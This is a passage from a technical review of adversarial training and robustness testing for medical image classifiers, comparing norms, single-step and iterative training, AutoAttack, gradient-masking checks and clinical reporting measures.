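DPAAT has the best figure in every column among the adversarial methods. Under I-FGSM, the most damaging attack in the table, it leads plain PGD training by 5.7 points on the lightweight networks but only 0.05 points on the larger ones. The paper doesn't report variation between repeated runs, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. If the second attack repeats all seven steps, DPAAT also needs about fifteen backward passes per batch instead of eight, so the methods are not compared at equal compute.

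The varying radius does not seem to improve robustness by itself. When Li and colleagues used it without the agreement term, robust accuracy was similar to that of plain PGD training and clean accuracy was higher. The agreement term alone gave the best clean accuracy but lower robustness. Using both gave the highest robust accuracy.

DPAAT perturbs images least when attacks damage them most, whereas Wang and colleagues found that robustness falls when hard images go unperturbed. These do not strictly conflict, because an image can be misclassified without being especially sensitive to attack. Still, the most sensitive images in a skin clinic may well be the ambiguous lesions, which Finlayson's imagined fraudster would also alter. A test of DPAAT should therefore report robust accuracy separately for borderline cases.

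The radius is hard to interpret because the paper states neither the pixel scale nor the image size. On a 224 by 224 colour image scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 perturbation of 0.3 spread evenly would change each value by 0.0008, or a fifth of an 8-bit grey level. Rounding to 8 bits would erase it, but an attacker could make changes that survive rounding by concentrating a perturbation of the same L2 size on a few hundred values.

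## How the choice of norm distorts the comparison of the two methods

Li and colleagues trained their skin-lesion models iteratively under L2, while SORA, the single-step method tested on tissue images, trains under L-infinity. We can't rank the methods by their published accuracies because the images differ. Even on the same images, we couldn't attribute a difference in accuracy to the training method, because the norm differs too.

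*Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that, with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, single-step training with a random start reached 45.82% robust accuracy under L-infinity at 8/255, and ten-step PGD training reached 67.73% under L2 at 128/255. Changing the norm and radius accounts for 16.6 points of this 22-point gap, because the same PGD training reached only 51.09% under L-infinity. The remaining five points can't be credited to the extra steps alone, because the learning-rate schedule and the test attack also differed.

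The figures above come from each run's best checkpoint. By the end of PGD training, robust overfitting had lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 points under L-infinity but only 2.5 under L2, which widened the gap between the norms from 16.6 to 22.3 points. The choice of checkpoint therefore affects the results more under L-infinity than under L2.

### Four models and eight numbers

To separate the two effects, a developer can train four models, one for each combination of method and norm, and test every model under both norms. The figures in this table are invented:

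| Trained model | Robust accuracy, L-infinity test | Robust accuracy, L2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step, L-infinity | 45% | 56% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 50% | 60% |
| Single-step, L2 | 29% | 67% |
| Iterative, L2 | 30% | 68% |

If a study trained only the single-step L-infinity model and the iterative L2 model, the single-step model would score higher under the L-infinity test (45% to 30%) and lower under the L2 test (56% to 68%). Neither result isolates the effect of the method, because the models also differ in training norm. That effect appears only between rows with the same training norm, where iterative training gains four or five points under L-infinity and one point under L2. When the gains differ like this, the developer should report both, since an average would not be accurate for either norm.

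The full design takes twice as much compute as the faulty comparison. With ten-step PGD, training the full design's four models takes a total of 26 backward passes per batch, compared with 13 for the faulty comparison's two. A developer who has enough compute to train only two models should train both under the norm in the threat model.

The two test balls must be the same for all four models, but the training radii can differ. *Subspace Adversarial Training* reports a case where a larger training radius helped. It restricts weight updates to a small set of directions, taken from an earlier training run before overfitting set in. Single-step models trained this way at 16/255 kept 46.11% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 44.20% for models trained at 8/255. A developer may therefore tune the training radius on held-out images, as long as each of the four models gets the same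 number of attempts.

The developer should also save the result for each image, because the overall percentages for each attack don't determine how often the model withstands both. If a model withstands the L-infinity attack on 45% of images and the L2 attack on 56%, it could withstand both on anywhere from 1% to 45% of images.

### The claim that L2 prevents collapse

The single-step L2 model belongs in the table because single-step training may fail less often under L2. Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 using single-step training under each norm. Under L-infinity at 8/255, accuracy against 50-step PGD collapsed, and the gradient's size rose as the collapse began. Under L2 at 32/255, the model stayed robust to L2 attacks of that radius, with no similar rise in the gradient's size.

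They attribute the difference to gradient concentration, which occurs when a few pixel values carry most of the gradient. For example, an image might have 100 pixel values, with ten gradient entries of size 1 and ninety of size 0.01. The L-infinity step changes all 100 values by the full radius. The ninety small entries make up only 8% of the gradient's L1 norm, and a slight change to the image could flip their signs, yet they determine the direction of ninety of those changes. The step points 70 degrees away from the gradient. An L2 step follows the gradient exactly and barely changes the ninety pixel values with small gradient entries.

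In their runs, the participation ratio (the effective number of pixel values that carry the gradient) fell sharply as the collapse began. This timing fits their account that the gradient's concentration in fewer pixel values causes the collapse, but the collapse could instead cause the concentration.

They offer a related explanation for why noise helps. Random noise much larger than many of the small gradient entries makes the entries more even in size, and they prove that it probably raises the participation ratio. Noise smaller than every entry tends to lower the ratio slightly. But the proof covers noise added to the gradient, whereas a random start adds noise to the image, which may change the gradient quite differently.

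### The radius changed along with the norm

The stable run used an L2 radius of 32/255, or about 0.125, so its perturbations were about one fourteenth as long as those in the run that collapsed. Shorter perturbations make collapse less likely under any norm.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the effect of L2 length separately. They took perturbations in which every entry had size 8/255 and set growing shares of the entries to zero, which reduced the L2 length but kept the L-infinity size at 8/255. The error of the linear approximation depended strongly on the L2 length in both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and was larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones.

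Single-step L2 training at larger radii is a better test of the norm. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports such runs on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Training was stable at an L2 radius of 1.5 and collapsed at around 2. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore occur in L2 training too, and Mehouachi and Jabari found it stable at a radius about one sixteenth of the one at which it collapsed here.

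These runs followed the training schedule of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, whose L-infinity runs with a zero start worked only up to 6/255. Converted to L2 length, that limit lies between 1.30 (6/255) and 1.52 (7/255), while the limit for L2 training lies between 1.5 and about 2. The L2 limit is therefore somewhere between equal to the L-infinity limit and about 50% larger.

Matching the attacks by the damage they do makes L2 look somewhat better, because an L2 step raises the linearised loss more than a sign step of the same length. If the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed, the L2 limit is 1.2 to 1.9 times the L-infinity limit. The norm may well help, but neither estimate is close to the factor of fourteen in the original contrast.

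The radius also affects the measured gap between the two methods. Rice and colleagues found PGD training only 0.8 points ahead of single-step training under L2, while Wong and colleagues found it 4.6 points ahead under L-infinity. The L2 radius was 128/255, or 0.50, a quarter of the radius at which single-step L2 training collapsed. The L-infinity radius was 8/255, which is large enough for zero-start training to collapse. Single-step training may have nearly matched PGD training under L2 mainly because the task was easier, so a comparison at an L2 radius of 1 or 1.5 would be more informative.

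The safe radius also depends on the images. In the same 2022 experiments, the researchers added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, a different one for each class. Single-step training at an L2 radius of 1.5 had been stable on the original images, but it collapsed when the pattern's strength was close to the radius. At a radius of 1, it did not collapse at any pattern strength they tried. Very weak patterns had little effect. In the corresponding L-infinity runs, very strong patterns let the network classify robustly from the pattern alone.

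Medical images could contain similar patterns, such as faint scanner noise that differs between hospitals and so correlates with the diagnosis. These experiments used no medical images, but they give a developer reason to repeat the radius sweep on their own data.

### Training with norms between L2 and L-infinity

Mehouachi and Jabari also trained single-step models under $L_p$ norms between these two, keeping the radius at 8/255. Models with $p$ of 32 or more were the most robust at first, then collapsed. Models with $p$ of 2 or 4 stayed stable but kept only 20% to 40% accuracy under 50-step L-infinity PGD. The highest stable $p$ was between about 16 and 32 on CIFAR-10 and higher on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, training failed at 16.

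But a constant radius does not keep the perturbations equally long. In an $L_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ with $p\ge 2$, the greatest L2 length is $\varepsilon d^{1/2-1/p}$, which a perturbation reaches when it changes all $d$ pixel values equally. For a 32 by 32 colour image and a radius of 8/255, this gives:

| $p$ | Greatest L2 length | Change to each pixel value at that length |
|---|---|---|
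| 2 | 0.03 | 0.14/255 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 1.1/255 |
| 16 | 1.05 | 4.8/255 |
| 32 | 1.35 | 6.2/255 |
| L-infinity | 1.74 | 8/255 |

Training at $p=4$ thus uses changes of about one grey level when they are spread evenly, so the model's weakness against an attack of eight grey levels is unsurprising. The highest safe $p$ on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a length between 1.05 and 1.35, close to the limit for ordinary FGSM training with a zero start. Length alone could therefore explain much of the pattern, although the networks differed.

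Because no fixed $p$ suited every dataset, Mehouachi and Jabari choose one for each image from its gradient $g$:

$$q=1+\frac{\tau\sqrt{d/\mathrm{PR}}-1}{\Delta H},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

PR is the participation ratio. The entropy gap $\Delta H$ measures how unevenly the gradient is spread and is zero when all its entries have the same size. The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable cosine between the training step and the gradient. Raising $\tau$ lowers $p$, which turns the step towards the gradient.

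In practice, the adaptive rule sets $\tau=\cos((1-\beta)\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the sign step. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary FGSM step. At $\beta=0.04$, a gradient with nearly equal entries gives $p\approx 26$, and one with the ten large and ninety small entries described above gives about 30. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation at $p=26$ is at most as long as a signed step of 5.9/255, so the adaptive rule shortens the step as well as changing its direction.

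A shorter step can help without any change of norm, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found when they cut the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 and gained nine points. A run with a signed step of about 6/255 would show how much of the adaptive method's benefit comes from length. Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison on Pan and Yao's benchmark, in a revised version of their paper, has no such run, but it does test the other ingredients separately. These are their CIFAR-10 results at $\beta=0.04$, with training time relative to zero-start FGSM:

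| Single-step training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive norm | 82.18% | 46.77% ± 0.14 | 1.02 |
| FGSM, noisy start and consistency term | 71.14% | 45.96% ± 5.85 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive norm, noisy start and consistency term | 78.23% | 49.62% ± 0.18 | 1.42 |

The consistency term penalises differences between the network's outputs for the noisy starting point and the attacked image. The highest figure, 49.62%, is within half a point of the best single-step methods in the benchmark, but the change of norm accounts for only part of it. With the same noisy start and consistency term, the ordinary FGSM step averaged 49.34% on two of three seeds. On the third seed, training collapsed at epoch 37, and the best checkpoint before that reached 39.21%.

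When training did not collapse, the adaptive norm added about 0.3 points of robust accuracy and 3 points of clean accuracy. Its larger benefit was preventing collapse, though three seeds give only a rough idea of how often training would collapse without it.

Training with the adaptive norm alone can also collapse, as it did late in the CIFAR-100 run at $\beta=0.04$. The published 24.27% accuracy under AutoAttack comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse, and Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger $\beta$ for this dataset. The benchmark used only L-infinity attacks at 8/255, so these results do not show how changing the training norm affects robustness to L2 attacks.

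### How far robustness in one norm carries over to another

Robustness to L2 perturbations guarantees very little robustness to L-infinity ones. A model that withstands every L2 perturbation up to a radius $r$ also withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to $r/\sqrt d$. For an L2 radius of 32/255, that is 0.58/255 on a 32 by 32 colour image and 0.08/255 on a 224 by 224 one. Real models may withstand larger L-infinity perturbations, but only a test can show how much larger. Mehouachi and Jabari describe their L2-trained model as having limited robustness to L-infinity attacks, which is unsurprising because its training perturbations were so small.

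They also found that accuracy under an L2 attack barely depended on $p$, and took this as a sign that L2 robustness is less sensitive to the training norm. The only radius they give for these experiments is 8/255. If the L2 attack also used this radius, its perturbations had a length of only 0.03, which spread evenly is about a seventh of a grey level per pixel value. Even a collapsed model could keep high accuracy under such a weak attack. Each test radius in the four-model design should therefore be large enough to separate good models from bad.

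When the radii match in length, transfer can be nearly complete, as it was for the small CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Some apparent failures of transfer may therefore come from mismatched radii, though nearly complete transfer is less likely for a disease that shows in a few pixels.

Li and colleagues tested skin-lesion classifiers under both norms. Their method, DPAAT, uses a separate radius for each image. Under the L2 attack, it beat plain PGD training by 2.3 points on the larger networks and 2.5 points on the lightweight ones. Under the L-infinity attack, its lead almost disappeared on the larger networks and more than doubled on the lightweight ones. But every adversarially trained model in the study used iterative training under L2, so the results fill only one of the four rows in the design. They don't show whether single-step training would do as well on skin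 images, or whether L-infinity training would transfer better.

### Training on both norms

If the threat model allows both kinds of perturbation, the developer can train on both. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh attack each image under every norm, then train either on the most damaging result or on all of them. They also prove that, for a simple statistical model of the data, a classifier must give up some robustness to one type of perturbation to gain robustness to another.

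Iterative training with a ten-step attack takes 11 backward passes per batch under one norm. Under two norms, it takes 21 if the model trains only on the worse of the two perturbations and 22 if it trains on both, so either choice roughly doubles the compute.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) combine the norms within a single search. At each step they compute one gradient, form a candidate step for each norm, and keep the candidate with the highest loss. With ten steps and two norms, this takes 11 backward passes, the same as ordinary PGD training, plus extra forward passes to compare the candidates.

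A single-step version would also need only one image gradient, since the sign step and the L2 step both use the same one. It would still rely on the loss being nearly linear out to the edge of each norm ball, and could collapse under either norm. The training log should therefore record PGD accuracy separately for L-infinity and L2.

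## Testing a trained model for robustness

A failed attack may only mean that the search was too weak, so developers test a trained model in stages. They check that the attack works on an undefended model, strengthen PGD until accuracy stops falling, run AutoAttack, and then design an attack for any unusual part of the defence. Most of these checks come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published the following year.

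### Checking the attack on an undefended model

The developer trains the same network without adversarial training and attacks it with the same code. Its accuracy should fall to nearly zero at the usual radii. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on ordinary models for five medical tasks, and the models misclassified almost every image.

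If the undefended model keeps much of its accuracy under attack, the attack is faulty. The radius may be on the wrong pixel scale, or the steps may be too long. For example, Dong and colleagues attacked an undefended retinal classifier at a radius of 1/255. Twenty-step PGD left it with 21.3% accuracy, while a gradient-free attack left it with 13.3%. Their PGD steps were as long as the radius, which may be too coarse to search such a small ball.

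Some defences also change the network in ways unrelated to security, such as adding a layer. Carlini and colleagues advise removing only the protective parts and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, the other changes are probably blocking it.

### Strengthening PGD until accuracy stops falling

The developer doubles the number of PGD steps until doubling no longer lowers accuracy. For everyday photographs with a perturbation radius of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of one grey level. They also recommend at least ten random starts. Medical studies have often done much less. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 papers and found that 14 used potentially strong attacks, but with very few steps and small radii.

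Accuracy can also level off because the attack is stuck. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that when the step size is fixed, the loss stops rising after a few steps, at a value that depends on the step size. The developer should therefore vary the step size too. Of the three sizes they compared across many models, a quarter of the radius most often worked best.

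The loss an attack maximises can matter more than its step size. On 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% when it maximised the cross-entropy and to 50.42% when it maximised the margin, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class.

Cross-entropy does worse because its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two diagnoses, the gradient is

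$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=(1-p_y)\,(\nabla_x z_{\mathrm{other}}-\nabla_x z_y)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct diagnosis and each $z$ is a score before the network turns it into a probability. If $p_y$ is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying every score by 100 can cause this without changing a single diagnosis.

### What AutoAttack adds

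AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested the attacks on 49 models. For each attack, the last column of the table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy under that attack and its accuracy under the best of the four.

| Attack | How it searches | What it catches | Worst shortfall |
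|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | PGD that adjusts its own step size | Badly chosen step sizes | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD on the DLR loss | The same search, aimed at up to nine wrong classes in turn | Gradients that vanish because of very large scores | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction | Some models whose gradients mislead PGD | 59 points |
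| Square Attack | Random changes, using only the model's scores, for 5,000 queries | Models with useless gradients | 70 points |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation radius. At set points, it checks whether at least 75% of the recent steps raised the loss. If not, it halves the step size and restarts from the best perturbation so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving.

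The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss solves the problem of scale by dividing one difference between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{k\ne y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct diagnosis scores 5 and the others score 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. It is still −0.5 if the scores are 500, 300 and 100, although the probability the model assigns to the wrong diagnoses is then about $e^{-200}$, too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent.

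This formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version in AutoAttack needs four, so neither works for the many medical classifiers with two diagnoses. A developer can maximise the margin instead, but the gradient formula above shows that with two classes, the margin and the cross-entropy have gradients in exactly the same direction. The margin therefore helps only where the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. FAB and Square Attack become more important because they are the only remaining attacks that search differently. A paper that reports AutoAttack on a two-class task, as Mouton and colleagues do for pneumonia, should state which attacks ran and with which losses.

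For 48 of the 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten points lower. The drop was modest for plain adversarial training. The single-step model of Wong and colleagues fell from 46.06% to 43.21%, and the PGD model of Mądry and colleagues from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the gap between them barely changed. The largest drops were for more elaborate defences, one of which fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

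AutoAttack is still the usual test. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for every new defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several radii and cites the 2019 checklist as the reason.

### Gradient masking and its signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking, in which fooling perturbations exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them:

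- A single-step attack fools the model more often than an iterative attack with the same radius, which suggests that the iterative search is stuck.
- A black-box attack fools the model more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- Random sampling of 100,000 or more points in the norm ball finds fooling perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- Accuracy does not fall as the radius grows.
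- Accuracy stays above zero at a huge radius. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity radius of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey.

If a single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one, this suggests that the target model's gradients are useless to an attacker, but only when the attacks are white-box. In transfer experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, FGSM did more damage than PGD on retinal images. Both attacks followed a surrogate's gradients, so the result is not evidence that the target's gradients were useless.

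If a medical classifier keeps its accuracy even under attacks with a huge radius, it may be classifying every image as healthy. No attack at any radius can lower the accuracy of such a model, so the developer should check whether the classifier still detects any disease before suspecting gradient masking.

A mismatch between the attack and the measure can also produce these signs. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked undefended chest X-ray models that score 18 findings, and measured how often the highest-scoring finding was correct. This top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the radius grew, and they suspected that the attack's 25 steps were too few. But top-3 accuracy, which compares the three highest-ranked findings, fell from 34.56% to 13% over a similar range of radii.

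Their transfer results show the same split. For the model trained on three combined datasets, top-1 accuracy fell to 4.78% under the white-box attack and to about 2.4% under attacks computed on other models. The white-box attack reduced top-3 accuracy more. It was probably weaker on top-1 accuracy because it raised a loss over all 18 findings, which doesn't necessarily displace the top one. The developer should choose an attack loss that matches the reported measure.

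Single-step training can fail without showing the first sign, because after catastrophic overfitting PGD fools the model far more often than FGSM does, as expected of a stronger attack. A study that tested Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed model only with FGSM would report that its robustness had doubled, although the model's accuracy under PGD was zero. Using FGSM to choose between checkpoints or methods would also favor the collapsed model over a sound one. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise against using FGSM as the only attack or testing only with the attack used in training.

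A model that shows none of the five signs may still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat passing the checklist as sufficient proof that a defence does not mask gradients, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues say that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their own, longer checklist.

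### Designing an attack for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it targets. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on a design that made gradients useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that did not rely on such a design, and it kept 47% accuracy at a radius of 0.031.

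"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three reasons a defence may lack useful gradients for an attacker to follow, and a way around each. One is that the defence includes an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding an image to 8 bits. A tiny change to a pixel value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, the attacker rounds as usual when computing the prediction, but treats rounding as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting approximate gradient is good enough to follow over many steps.

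Some defences behave randomly at test time, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Dong and colleagues describe a medical example, MedRDF, which makes noisy copies of an image, denoises them and takes a majority vote among the predictions. An attack on MedRDF should average over the noise and compute the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier, because attacking the classifier alone would test a different system from the one the hospital uses.

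The remaining cause is a very long chain of computations, as in a defence that runs an optimisation on each image before classifying it. Gradients can shrink to nothing or grow without limit along the chain. The attacker avoids this by searching only among images that the optimisation would leave unchanged.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

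A network from plain single-step or iterative adversarial training has no extra component at test time, so the attack needs less adapting. The developer should still test the network using several attack losses and perturbations transferred from a similar model.

### Clinical measures under attack

Robust accuracy should be reported with a baseline, such as the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. Suppose a test set has 800 healthy patients and 200 with the disease. A classifier detects 90% of the diseased patients (its sensitivity) and correctly identifies 90% of the healthy ones (its specificity), so its clean accuracy is 90%. Under attack, sensitivity falls to 30% and specificity to 85%. The classifier is right about 60 diseased and 680 healthy patients, so its robust accuracy is 74%. That is lower than the 80% it would score by labeling every patient healthy, with or without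 an attack.

Accuracy fell by 16 points, but sensitivity fell by 60. A paper should therefore report sensitivity and specificity under attack separately, at a decision threshold fixed beforehand on clean validation images. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, also reveals this drop. In this example it is 57.5% under attack, while a model that always answers "healthy" scores 50%. Mouton and colleagues use balanced accuracy because their classes are unequal in size. Under AutoAttack, it fell from 83.68% to 73.85% for their adversarially trained pneumonia model and from 76.08% to 57.45% for their tissue model.

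AUC under attack depends on which images are attacked, because it measures how diseased images rank against healthy ones. Suppose a diseased image scores 0.80, a healthy one scores 0.60, and the attacker can move any score by 0.15. Attacking both images changes the scores to 0.65 and 0.75, which reverses their order and lowers the AUC of this pair from 1 to 0. If the attacker alters only the diseased image, the scores are 0.65 and 0.60 and the AUC stays at 1, even though a classifier with a decision threshold of 0.70 now misses the disease.

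On X-rays with several possible findings, the result also depends on which finding the attacker targets. Ghamizi and colleagues compared an ordinary attack with one that pushed the model towards diseases that rarely occur together with its original diagnosis. For a model trained on NIH chest X-rays, top-1 accuracy was 13.78% under the ordinary attack and 2.69% under the targeted one, but the AUC under the targeted attack was still 0.78. The best model also depended on the measure used. Under the ordinary white-box attack, the NIH model had the highest top-1 accuracy, but a model trained on PadChest had the highest top-3 accuracy, 34.94% against 21.41%.

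Attack success rates can reverse a ranking too. If model A has 60% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, an attack succeeds on a quarter of the images that A classifies correctly without it. If model B has 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, the attack succeeds on a third. A looks more robust by this measure, though B gives more correct diagnoses under attack. Ghamizi and colleagues instead define the success rate as one minus robust accuracy, which makes it 55% for A and 40% for B. A paper that reports a success rate must therefore state which images are in the denominator.

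### Combining several attacks

An attacker needs only one attack to work, so the developer should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. One defence in Croce and Hein's evaluation kept 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% accuracy under the four attacks in AutoAttack. The average is 43.0%, but the model classified only 18.50% of images correctly under all four. This is lower than its accuracy under the strongest attack because other attacks succeeded on some images where that one failed.

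Including a weak attack makes a model look more robust when accuracy is averaged across attacks, but it cannot raise accuracy based on the worst case for each image. Carlini and colleagues also point out that the per-image figure prevents an unhelpful result in which one model is better against one attack and another model is better against a different one.

### Sampling error, seeds and model selection

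Medical test sets are often small. If a model withstands the attack on a share $p$ of $n$ independent test images, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 240 images and 43% robust accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is 43% ± 6.3 points, or about 37% to 49%. Sensitivity is less certain because it is calculated only from images that show disease. If 60 of the 240 do, a sensitivity of 50% has an interval of ±12.7 points. Images from the same patient are not independent, so having several per patient widens the interval further.

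Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose one model withstands the attack on 103 of 240 images and the other on 115, a difference of 5 points. Ignoring the pairing gives an interval of about ±9 points for the difference. If only the first model withstands the attack on 12 of the images and only the second on 24, accounting for the pairing narrows the interval to about ±4.9 points, so the difference is just distinguishable from zero. This calculation requires the result for each image, which papers seldom include.

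These intervals apply to one trained model and do not include the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which can be larger. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, random-start single-step training had a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three seeds. Even if the standard deviation across seeds is only one point, the 95% interval for a method's average is about ±2.5 points with three seeds and ±1.2 with five. A developer comparing training methods therefore needs several seeds for each method as well as enough test images.

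Choosing a model by its test results biases its reported robust accuracy upwards. If 20 candidate models all have a true robust accuracy of 43%, the best of them on 240 test images will score about 49% on average, provided their errors are independent. Checkpoints from one run make similar errors, so the bias is smaller for them but not zero. The developer should choose checkpoints, training radii and loss weights on separate validation images, attacked with an iterative method. Mouton and colleagues did this, comparing 12 to 32 settings for each adversarially trained model on validation data.

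The developer may tune the attack on the test images, because a white-box attacker could also try many step sizes and starting points on a given image. Keeping the most damaging result for each image therefore matches the threat model.

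## What the medical studies measured and why their numbers do not line up

Few published medical studies run tests as thorough as those just described. Dong and colleagues come closest, because they fixed the norm, radius and attacks and changed only the training method. But their benchmark leaves out FGSM training, and other medical studies differ from it and from one another in nearly every setting.

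### A fixed protocol for iterative training

For their main experiments, Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, for 100 epochs on images attacked with PGD, with perturbations bounded by 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. One of their datasets, Messidor, has 1,200 retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. They used 960 for training, which leaves 240 for testing.

With two diagnoses to choose between, the undefended network classified 71.3% of clean images correctly. At 8/255, FGSM lowered this to 24.2% and PGD to 0.0%. The PGD-trained network scored 58.8% on clean images, 43.3% under PGD and 42.1% under AutoAttack.

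With two classes, a model that always gives the more common diagnosis is right at least half the time, so the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy of 58.8% is at most 8.8 points better. Dong and colleagues do not report what share of the test images belong to the more common class. If it were 58%, the network's accuracy would be almost no evidence that it had learned anything. The 95% interval for 240 images is about ±6 points, so even if the share were 60%, the test could not distinguish the network's accuracy from that of always giving the more common diagnosis.

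The comparison is worse under attack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the same two-class task. MPAdvT is a training method by Xu and colleagues that varies the radius, and HAT is another, developed on everyday photographs.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 58.8% | 57.5% | 52.3% | 42.1% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 58.3% | 46.3% | 25.4% |
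| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 52.5% | 49.2% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 58.7% | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% | 46.3% | 20.0% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, all five adversarially trained networks do worse than a classifier that always gives the same answer. At 4/255, the best of them beat 50% by only 2.5 points.

MART has the lowest accuracy of the five at 1/255 and the highest at 8/255, so a paper that tested at only one radius could rank it worst or best. Its accuracy also barely changes, falling by one image out of 240 between clean images and attacks at 1/255. A network that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis would behave like this. Sensitivity and specificity could show whether MART's network does so, but Dong and colleagues report only accuracy for this task.

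### Rankings that change with the network and the attack

Dong and colleagues conclude from the ResNet-18 results that PGD training and MART are more robust than TRADES and HAT. But they also trained a larger network, Wide-ResNet-28-10, and a lightweight one, MobileNetV2. These are the AutoAttack results at 8/255 with all four grades of retinopathy:

| Training | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | MobileNetV2 |
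|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.3% | 41.5% | 24.2% |
| TRADES | 12.5% | 42.8% | 25.0% |
| MART | 36.7% | 40.3% | 26.8% |
| MPAdvT | 29.8% | 43.7% | 27.0% |
| HAT | 1.7% | 43.9% | 27.5% |

HAT ranks last on ResNet-18 but first on MobileNetV2 and the Wide-ResNet. Dong and colleagues say that robustness depends strongly on network capacity, and the Wide-ResNet does beat MobileNetV2 by 13 to 18 points with every training method. But capacity cannot explain HAT's score on ResNet-18, because HAT did far better on the lightweight MobileNetV2. Unsuitable settings or an unlucky run might explain it, but the tables give only one figure per model and no spread over seeds.

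On the Wide-ResNet, the five methods scored within 3.6 points of each other, a difference of about nine test images. The choice of network therefore made more difference than the choice of method, so readers can learn very little about training methods by comparing two medical papers that use different networks.

The choice of test attack can also reverse a ranking. On the four-grade task with ResNet-18, accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 was 20.4% for the undefended network, 19.2% for TRADES and 13.3% for HAT. If FGSM were the only test, both defences would appear to weaken the network. Under PGD, however, the accuracies were 0.0%, 15.4% and 11.3%, respectively. The undefended network's accuracy under FGSM was lower at 4/255 (9.2%) than at 8/255, so the larger step was evidently overshooting.

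Even 20-step PGD was sometimes too weak to show how vulnerable a network was. On skin photographs with two diagnoses, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the undefended network had 12.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 1.6% under AutoAttack.

Stronger tests are affordable, at least for small test sets. On one A100 graphics processor, Dong and colleagues recorded these average times for generating attacks on ResNet-18:

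| Attack | Retinal photographs | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.6 s | 1.9 s |
| PGD, 20 steps | 22.6 s | 40.3 s |
| Square Attack | 548.1 s | 1,769.3 s |
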